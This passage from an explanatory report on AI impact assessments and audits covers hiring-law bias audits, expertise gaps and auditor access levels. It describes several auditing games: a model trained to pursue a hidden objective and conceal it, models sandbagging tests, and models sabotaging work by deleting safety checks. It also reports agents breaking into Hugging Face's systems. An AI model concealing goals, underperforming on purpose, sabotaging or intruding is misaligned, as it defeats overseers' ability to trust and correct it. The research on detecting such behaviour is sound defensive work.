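Some developers used to publish more. Meta's reports scored 3 on bias for its early models up to Llama 2, but 1 for Llama 4 in 2025. The decline across the industry has not been steady, since models released in the third quarter of 2025 had the highest average score on bias since early 2023. At least some of the missing detail is a choice. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, one of whom called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate and said their company often ran such evaluations only if they helped sell the product, affected business results or were legally required.

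### Turning a worry into a test

Even a team with full information would have to work out how to test for a harm. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, analysed 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming company and interviewed eight of its staff. The systems recommended music and podcasts or handled subscriptions, and none of the findings concern language models. The company had written a template with more than two dozen questions, trained its teams and assigned each team a representative with further training, which is more support than most councils could offer.

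The teams were good at naming possible harms. One pointed out that a model made compilations only for artists with a minimum number of tracks, so newer artists could lose listeners. The teams found it much harder to measure the harms. They did not know how to evaluate a model for fairness. When a system performed worse in some part of the world, they struggled to determine whether gaps in the data had caused it. They also lacked suitable metrics, baselines for comparison, and thresholds for deciding when to act.

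Suppose the council's team finds that the chatbot gives complete answers to 94 of 100 questions in fluent English and to 89 of 100 in halting English. The metric is the share of complete answers. A baseline would be how well the council's phone staff serve the same two groups, and a threshold would be the gap at which the council delays the launch. The team also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. If the chatbot served both groups equally well, samples of this size would still show a gap of at least five points, in either direction, about one time in four. Someone without statistical training could easily read the result as proof of unfair treatment, or dismiss it because both scores look high.

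Teams at the streaming company were short of time, engineers and data, as well as knowledge. Some had inherited old systems they did not fully understand, and others depended on systems that another team controlled. The assessments still led to formal projects that improved recommendations and search. Ashar and colleagues don't say how many of the 107 assessments ran into each obstacle, and they studied only one company.

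Companies elsewhere report similar trouble. In a summary of its research, the Future of Privacy Forum lists uneven skill in judging risks and uncertainty about how to measure whether safeguards work. Berrick gives the example of a chatbot that produces far fewer stereotypes in tests after the company adds safeguards. The company can't be sure the improvement will carry over to real use, where conditions differ. Some harms have no widely accepted metric.

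Leaders can also put pressure on staff who assess risk. When staff warn that a use of AI is very risky, leaders may ask them to focus on safeguards instead. If nobody can measure whether the safeguards work, that request may amount to approving the use.

A good template might help a team without specialists. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), an early study, tested three templates with 38 students who had some knowledge of machine learning. The templates came from the US government's council of chief information officers, the Canadian government and Microsoft. The students worked in teams of three or four, each playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. In one 80-minute class, each team assessed an imagined video chatbot that was either general-purpose or built to interview job candidates.

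The templates made students think of new harms. Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Only five students named stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which included it as something to consider. The American template had a question about children, and several students who used it then raised the effect on children. Teams seem likely to overlook harms that their template leaves out.

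The students' answers were less convincing. The students had only a paragraph about the product, and one team said it had made "a lot of assumptions" about how people would develop and use it. The Canadian template converted answers into a risk score that several students could not interpret. Some students with technical training could not follow the legal questions. All three templates fit the general-purpose chatbot poorly because some of their questions assumed a known use. Many questions about safeguards were only about whether a procedure existed, as one student noticed, so a team could get credit for a procedure that didn't work.

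Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and regard their numbers as suggestive. The participants were students, who have less experience than practitioners, and Johnson and Heidari kept the description short to imitate an early product idea. The students used the template versions available in March 2023, and Canada has since added questions to its template.

### When the law prescribes the test

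New York City sets the metric that assessors of hiring software must use. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms and publication of those audits. Since July 2023, employers who rely heavily on software to score or select job candidates have had to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. Such software is easier to test than a chatbot because it gives each candidate a score or a yes or no, which an auditor can count.

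The main measure in Local Law 144 is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If hiring software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that it doesn't require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity.

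In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city kept no public register, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

The ratios themselves were often uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the software selected s, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate must lie within these limits:

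**s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)**

The group's selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the software rejected them, and highest if they all belong to it and the software selected them. Suppose that, in the example above, another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. The selection rate for women could then be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, or 27% to 60%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, so the reported 0.8 doesn't establish whether the software selected women at a lower rate than men.

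In the published audits with enough information to calculate this, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one. If they had the same make-up as the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few applicant records, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which gives every group roughly the same result however biased the software is. Auditors may also combine records from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

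The metric also has flaws. For software that scores candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how the groups' scores differ elsewhere in the range. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, all 20 could be men.

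People drew strong conclusions despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of any bias, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", sometimes without demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

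Many of the auditors were specialists, so ignorance alone doesn't explain audits like these. Filippi and his colleagues worked at Holistic AI, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick's team collected. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of another auditing firm, lists the law's metrics and the reliability of the data among the problems they met. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even an expert who follows such rules fully can therefore produce an audit that proves little.

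### One problem or seventeen

Officials have to judge whether these audits meet the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had done this. The department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff went through the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

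This is the clearest case in the literature of assessors who did not, and perhaps could not, tell a weak audit from a sound one. Nobody has ruled on the comptroller's list, so the department may not have missed all 16 of the possible violations on it. Finding some of the problems also took more care than expertise. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the list covers data, methods and the independence of auditors, but also whether companies had posted their audits properly. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts these audits and has an interest in how the city enforces the law.

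The department relied mostly on complaints to find violations, and the comptroller also tested this process with calls to the city's helpline about hiring software. Three quarters of the test calls never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including more use of the technology office's expertise. It declined to investigate all the potential violations.

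The city has also had trouble keeping track of its own AI. City & State (2026) reports that the comptroller, in a further review, criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

### How missing expertise makes an assessment shallow

Together, these findings suggest how missing expertise could lead to a shallow assessment. Some of the steps are well documented, but no study has traced all of them in a single case.

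The problem starts when a team has a worry it cannot turn into a test. The head of the housing benefit service may suspect that the chatbot gives vaguer answers to people who write poor English. If nobody knows how to test this, the team may be tempted to use the vendor's score on a published bias benchmark instead, even though that score has no construct validity for this purpose. The shortage of metrics is documented at the streaming company. There is also some evidence that developers test what is easy to test. Developers and outside evaluators reported on sensitive content more consistently than on any other subject, and one developer told Reuel and colleagues that it is easier to define and measure than the others. Buyers may settle for a ready-made score for the same reason, but this is an inference.

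A team that cannot question the vendor's documents may copy their claims into its own report. There is evidence that buyers often fail to get answers from vendors. Gerchick and colleagues also found that different employers had published audits of the same vendor's tools with many identical results. The law allows auditors to pool data, so this may have been legitimate, but readers could not tell how much each audit revealed about the employer that posted it. No study shows that teams copy documents because they can't judge them, and they may just be short of time.

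Finally, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. A team that cannot tell a weak result from a strong one may record only that a test took place. In New York, both the "passed" labels and the department's review are good evidence that weak audits get through. The claim that greater expertise would have stopped them is again an inference. The department could have asked the technology office for help but did not.

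Missing expertise is a plausible cause of shallow assessments, but we don't know how much it contributes, because lack of time, weak rules and commercial pressure could produce much the same reports. If the council hired a specialist but gave them only a week and no power to delay the launch, the assessment might not be much better.

### What engineers may not see

The expertise a team lacks may not be technical. Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, distinguish domain experts, who have training in a field such as law or data science, from experiential experts, who live with the situation being evaluated or are close to someone who does. They argue that an evaluation needs both, and that its results can be misleading if evaluators ask either group about matters outside its knowledge.

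The main example comes from Togo, where the government used machine learning and mobile phone records during the Covid-19 pandemic to decide who should receive cash payments. Privacy and development specialists had written about surveillance, consent and the danger that someone could identify people from the records. People in rural villages worried instead about what would happen if their spouse, household or neighbours saw the data.

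The researchers almost missed this because they first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. They then explained the records with pictures and stories and asked villagers how they would feel if particular people saw the records. This time the villagers had plenty to say. They had always understood their own lives, but the first questions were better suited to a data specialist.

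The council's privacy officer might likewise concentrate on whether the model reveals personal data from its training, and overlook whether the chat page keeps old conversations. A resident who shares a phone with a violent partner might ask the chatbot whether she can claim housing benefit if she moves out, and the partner could then open the page and read the conversation. Anyone can test for this by closing the chat and reopening it, and the vendor can fix it without changing the model.

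For the council's chatbot, the different kinds of knowledge might contribute as follows. This division is illustrative and does not come from a study.

| Who | What they can contribute | What they cannot settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits officers | Whether an answer is right and complete, and which mistakes would cost a resident money | Whether a good result on 30 questions supports a claim about thousands |
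| Lawyers and privacy officers | Which duties apply, and what the contract should oblige the vendor to disclose | Whether the chatbot really leaks data or treats groups differently |
| Technical evaluators | How to design the sample, vary the wording and estimate the error rate | What the benefit rules are, and which errors do the most harm |
| Residents | How people ask for help, who else sees their phone, and what they do after a confusing answer | How common an error is, or whether a confident answer is correct |

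The studies of practice offer some support for these limits. Ashar and colleagues found that many remedies at the streaming company required deep knowledge of the product, and that readers needed it even to understand the answers in the assessments. In the classroom study, technically trained students struggled with the legal terms.

Kahn and Kohli's short argument is based mainly on one privacy project that did not involve a language model. The argument shows that specialists can miss a kind of harm, but not how often they do. Kahn and Kohli also do not say who should decide when experts and residents disagree. Lived experience does not replace measurement, either. If residents say that the chatbot talks down to people with disabilities, someone still has to define what that means and find out how often it happens.

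People outside the field can contribute more when they can follow the documents. For *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues asked a total of 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. Some worked from a full impact assessment report and others from a short card describing the system's purpose, risks and benefits in plain terms. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The experiment tested how well people used an assessment, not how thorough the assessment was, and a clear card would spread the errors of a shallow assessment just as efficiently.

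## What more access adds to an assessment

Even a team with the right mix of benefits officers, lawyers and technical staff can examine only what it has access to, and those with the strongest duty to judge a system often have the least access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the model's owner as the typical white-box investigator and an outside regulator called in after an incident as the typical black-box one. Many researchers therefore want developers to give more access. Recent experiments support this mainly for questions where a model or its developer may be hiding something. For other questions, such as whether a system treats two groups alike, testing the system with more prompts can help more than examining its internals.

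### The case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues argued for more access in early 2024, outside audits of the leading commercial models had relied mainly on inputs and outputs. Their central objection to this approach is that a finite number of questions can reveal a failure but can't rule out failures without further assumptions. The rule of three, for example, assumes that the test questions resemble real ones.

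A black-box tester can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. A customer who uses the same model without the filter may get an answer.

Access to the weights allows several kinds of test that black-box access does not:

- An auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use the result to search for inputs that cause failures. A black-box tester has to search largely by trial and error.
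- An auditor can train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities return. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and a small number of new examples can bring it back.
- An auditor can examine the activations for signs of what the model has registered about a user or a task.

More access gives testers less of an advantage in searching for failures than it seems to, because black-box testers can develop attacks on models with public weights and then try them on closed models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

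Access to activations could help an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the replies to a self-declared conservative and a self-declared liberal, but only on the questions the auditor thinks to ask. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier on the model's activations to tell the two users apart. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence than similar replies that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics. If it succeeds, which seems likely when the user has just stated their politics, the auditor learns only that the information is present, not whether it changes the answers.

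Casper and colleagues also argue for outside-the-box access, which includes access to a developer's records and its own test results. If the records show that an unrepresentative group of people rated the answers used in training, an auditor knows which social biases to test for. The test results show which tests an auditor can skip.

### Access, information and time

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define that term. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. They believe these levels match the Code's three standards of good practice.

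| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query several versions, including one without safety training; read its written reasoning; switch filters on and off | The system prompt, topics excluded from training, a list of safeguards and how well they perform, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
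| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on their own data and see the probabilities of possible next words | Also the methods behind the internal tests and the settings used to run the model | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change activations, and choose how further training works | Also full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 gives more access than many evaluators get, and much of its value comes from the version of the model without safety training. When an ordinary model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge or be refusing, and the version without safety training helps an evaluator tell which. Charnock and colleagues thought companies could feasibly provide AL2. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

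They also argue that access, information and time can't generally replace one another. A team with the whole training set but only black-box access would still struggle to find a hidden trigger, and a team with the weights but only a few days could make little use of them. They base this judgement on the literature and on discussions with experts. Several research groups have tested parts of it, either before or since.

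### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known test is a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, using the model with a fondness for chocolate in recipes. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which score answers during training in place of people. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the preparation:

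1. The researchers trained a version of Claude on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. Besides the liking for chocolate, these included a preference for a style of naming variables that programmers in the language Python don't normally use.
2. They trained the model to exploit these biases in its answers.
3. They trained it to conceal this objective when someone asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and samples of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send requests and read replies, and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

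Every team had either both the weights and the training data or neither, so this result does not prove that auditors need white-box access, although it is often cited as proof. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on the samples of training data. The data included documents that explicitly described the biases, so reading or searching it could have been as useful as any study of the weights. A real developer's data would rarely contain such a direct clue. The game also had only one model and only one team without privileged access.

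The model's outputs also sometimes revealed the objective. The concealment training had covered what the model wrote as an assistant, so the researchers had it write the user's next message instead. Sheshadri and colleagues report that 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the objective, as did 11.4% of the model's attempts to complete a third-person description of the assistant. They class both techniques as black-box, so a team without the weights could have found a lead if it had thought to try one and its interface had allowed it.

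Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3, whose weights are public. After concealment training, both techniques almost always failed. A sparse autoencoder did find a feature that was active when the model exploited the biases, including seemingly unrelated ones such as recommending films and quoting countries' populations. But the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers did not know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

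Later work is less favourable to white-box methods. In *AuditBench* (2026), which tested auditing tools on models with planted behaviours, white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. Researchers plant these behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the results of all such tests can vary greatly with how they do it. It also cautions that a tool that finds planted behaviours may not find those that arise naturally.

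### More access and still the wrong answer

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set specialists the harder task of detecting sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than one could. A model that sandbags may seem too weak to be dangerous. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

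In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes to the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% sure that all three harmless models were sandbagging. They put the chance at only 25% for one that really was, and recommended deploying only that model.

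The assessors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They classified two models correctly, one fewer than they would have by calling every model harmless.

The extra access did help in other ways. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, though they also gave false alarms. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way before testing them for dangerous abilities.

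The investigators were specialists with more access than almost any outside assessor gets, and their most confident conclusions were wrong. The result is more a warning than an estimate of how often such errors happen, because it comes from one team and five models, and the opposing team was trying to mislead the investigators.

A skilled reader can also succeed with much less access. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. Sam Bowman, who helps audit Anthropic's models before release, classified all five correctly within two hours. He worked from an automated auditor's reports and about 2,100 transcripts it had produced. The reports by themselves exposed only one saboteur.

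Bowman did not need to look inside the models because they had not learned to hide what they were doing. Some deleted safety checks or wrote about their plans, but someone still had to read the right transcripts and recognise the evidence. An outsider might have found this harder, because the models misbehaved mostly on tasks like Anthropic's internal work, which an outsider might not think to test.

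### Measuring what each resource adds

Games like these compare a few teams that differ in several ways at once. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied the auditor's resources separately. They published their study on 25 November, so other researchers have had little time to test it. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose something an auditor might want to know, and gather cases in which they already know the answer.
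2. They train a probe, a small neural network that plays the auditor, to work out the answer from what an auditor could see.
3. They vary three things: how far into the model the probe can see, how many queries or transcripts it gets, and how many weights it has. The number of weights stands for the auditor's computing power.
4. They test every combination on new cases.
5. They look for different combinations that score equally well. If one has less access but more data, data can replace access for that task.

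They use two measures of success. The one for estimates is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimates and the true values. If a probe estimates two gaps as 0.14 and 0.28 when they are 0.10 and 0.30, its errors are 0.04 and 0.02, and the mean absolute error is 0.03.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a method distinguishes between the two answers to a yes-or-no question. For example, a lie-detecting probe scores each reply for how likely it is to be a lie. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

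Most of a probe's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is high. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If one reply in 100 is a lie, 10,000 replies would produce 93 correct alarms and 693 false ones, so about one alarm in eight would be right.

**Estimating unfairness.** The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

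**fairness gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |**

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced the mean absolute error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs enough outputs to estimate two averages.

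The council's comparison of fluent and halting English is similar. More questions would help the council tell a real gap from chance, but access to the model's weights would probably add little.

**Detecting substituted answers.** A developer who wants to pass an audit could answer an auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing substitutes that changed the prediction but looked plausible. A probe given only the prediction did no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or no alone does not show which input produced it.

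More access helped considerably. Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. Increasing the number of queries helped up to about 100 per model.

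Only the third task, detecting lies, involved language models. It used four models with public weights, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, each with 24 to 72 billion weights. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the main set, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly a question it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

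Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with only the nearest layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A probe with the nearest layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

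These averages combine results that differ widely between models. Probes using only the text of the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's. Mistral's was also an exception because more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. If regulators base an access rule on one model, it may therefore require too much or too little access for another.

An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model will lie, so Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. In these, a model denied knowing something after a user stated a harmful intention, chose a different answer under similar pressure, or claimed the opposite of how it usually describes itself. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind used in training to 0.67 on the new ones.

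More access sometimes made lie detection worse. When models changed their answer under pressure, probes did best with only a summary of the word probabilities and did worse when given more of the model's internals. With 3,000 training transcripts, they did no better than guessing on two models. Adding transcripts also tended to lower scores on new kinds of lie. The probes had probably learned to recognise something particular to the training set, such as traces of the instruction to deceive, instead of lying in general.

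If a developer reports that its lie detector scores 0.99, an assessment team should ask which lies the detector was trained on and which it was tested on. The score is weak evidence that the detector will work on a model that lies for reasons those examples don't cover.

The study does not establish how much access auditors need. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, and a language model may behave differently. The study covers only access to activations, not access to documents, training data or interviews with staff. It also doesn't measure auditors' skill. The main charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, and the method allows researchers to keep the best of several probe designs. An auditor without an answer key could not tell which run was best. The scores therefore apply to an auditor who chooses well, although Goyal and colleagues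 note that a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

The findings qualify Charnock and colleagues' claim that the different kinds of access can't replace one another. Whether more data can make up for a lack of access to a model's internals seems to depend on the question and the model.

### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the conclusions an auditor wants to be able to draw. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. These levels describe how far others can rely on an audit's result, whereas Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what an evaluator receives.

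| Assurance level | Typical basis | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information about one system | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
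| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; grey-box access, internal records and interviews | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in anything the auditors did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring; tampered hardware |
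| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead. A company may have a well-controlled public chatbot but use a riskier model internally. It may also change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit.

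Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all advanced AI. They roughly estimate that it costs $300,000 to $600,000. They recommend AAL-2, at $1 million or more, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year, but money is not the main obstacle to reaching them.

One obstacle is that auditors cannot rule out a hidden model or training run unless they know they have seen everything, and an employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could try to account for all the computing power a company uses, but the methods are immature. Another is that the information that would reassure outsiders is often what a company most needs to protect. Cryptography may eventually let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model,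 but so far the techniques have worked only on small systems. The third is that a conclusion can become outdated almost immediately, so auditors would need monitoring that detects important changes as they happen.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Practice later that year was far from either level. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They were investigating one incident rather than auditing the company, but the limits on their access show how much the terms still depended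 on the developer.

No city council will commission an audit of this kind, but a council's assessment team can copy the wording of the example conclusions. The team might write: "Over three weeks, we put 300 questions to the chatbot through the residents' web page. We did not see the system prompt. We found no serious errors." Casper and colleagues likewise conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing the auditors' access and methods.

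### Why developers limit access

Companies have serious reasons to limit access to their models. The weights cost a great deal to produce, and a thief could run them without the developer's safeguards. Training data may contain personal information that privacy law protects. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another. Evaluators may also use a version of the model without safety training, which would be dangerous if someone misused it.

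Limited access also carries some risk. Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered details of a model's internal structure from the word probabilities it returned. Longer evaluations take staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the version customers get.

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study the inside of a model without taking a copy. A developer can run the auditors' programs on its own servers and return only the results, or let the auditors work in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 300 inspectors visiting nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional penalties can discourage leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Companies regularly hire researchers from competitors, so a company's own employees may be a greater risk to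 its secrets than auditors are.

There is a strong case against handing over the weights, but a much weaker one against supervised access. If the result from Goyal and colleagues holds more widely, a developer could give auditors much of what they need to detect a familiar kind of lie by sharing activations from a single layer. But the safeguards aren't fully proven. Charnock and colleagues say the safeguards can "likely" deal with the risks, and the most protective tools are still too slow or awkward for the largest models.

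Companies have also argued that outside auditors don't need to examine a system's internals. While lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The fairness experiment supports it somewhat for one kind of question, but the experiment with substituted answers shows how badly input-output testing can fail when the auditor can't trust the party supplying the outputs.

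### Access, skill, standards or incentives

Researchers disagree about what most limits assessments. Some, such as Casper and colleagues, blame a lack of access. They are right that some tests are impossible without enough access, however good the auditor, and this matters most when a developer has something to hide. But the sandbagging game shows that people with good access can still reach the wrong conclusion.

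A shortage of skill, rather than of access, could also explain why assessments are difficult. Brundage and colleagues describe a shortage of talent and propose accrediting auditors and training academic researchers to join them. Bowman's success with transcripts is consistent with this explanation, as is the experience of the streaming company's teams, who had access to their own systems but could not measure fairness. But the investigators in the sandbagging game were specialists, so part of the problem is that nobody has reliable methods for the hardest questions.

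Others are more concerned about the lack of agreed standards. Without them, a company can look for a lenient auditor, and readers can't compare one audit with another. Brundage and colleagues want an independent body to inspect auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. They also warn that standards can turn into box-ticking, and that AI changes in months while standards usually take years to develop. New York's hiring law shows that a shared standard is not enough if it prescribes a weak measure.

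One explanation is that companies give outsiders little access because they gain little from giving more. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition is making many of them more secretive about their data and designs. Legal pressure is often weak too. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, which defines a critical incident narrowly. Auditors also have reason to be cautious, since a company could sue over an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses and give careful auditors some legal protection.

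For the most advanced models, incentives probably come first, because they determine whether a developer grants access and whether anyone pays for skilled people to use it. Some proposals would embed evaluators inside developers, which would address access, but the developer would still have to agree or be required by law to let them in. The council, by contrast, can learn most of what it needs to know about its chatbot from the answers, the logs, the system prompt and the guidance pages. Its vendor can provide all of these without exposing the model's weights. The council can require them in the contract, but finding someone who can use them well is harder.

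None of these experiments gave the same access to teams with different levels of skill, so they can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

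## Tools that do part of the specialist's work

A council whose contract gives it access to the logs and system prompt still needs someone who can use them. Software now does some of this work by running hundreds of tests, generating new ones, probing a model about a suspected flaw, and processing more transcripts than a team of people could read.

| Task | What the user supplies | What the tool produces | What the user must still do |
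|---|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed test | Questions, ideal answers and a marking rule | A score and a record of every answer | Choose questions that represent real use, and check the marking |
| Inventing test conversations | Short descriptions of situations to try | Transcripts with scores and summaries | Think of the situations, and read the worst transcripts |
| Investigating a model | Access to the model and a limit on time or tokens | A list of suspected flaws | Confirm each suspicion with a separate test |
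| Reading transcripts | Transcripts and a description of what to look for | Flagged passages with explanations | Make sure the transcripts are complete, and judge the flags |

### Running a fixed test

Engineers call software that runs tests a harness. A widely used one is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released for free in 2024. A test in Inspect has three parts. The dataset holds the questions and ideal answers. The solver determines how the model answers, including its system prompt and any tools. The scorer compares each answer with the ideal one, by exact matching or by having another language model mark it. Inspect then reports the average score with a margin of error and saves every exchange. It comes with more than a hundred ready-made tests.

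The council's IT manager could load the 300 housing benefit questions into a harness such as Inspect, run them overnight and repeat the run after every update. Someone who can program would first have to connect Inspect to the finished chatbot, because by default Inspect sends questions straight to a model, which would bypass the council's guidance pages and the vendor's filters.

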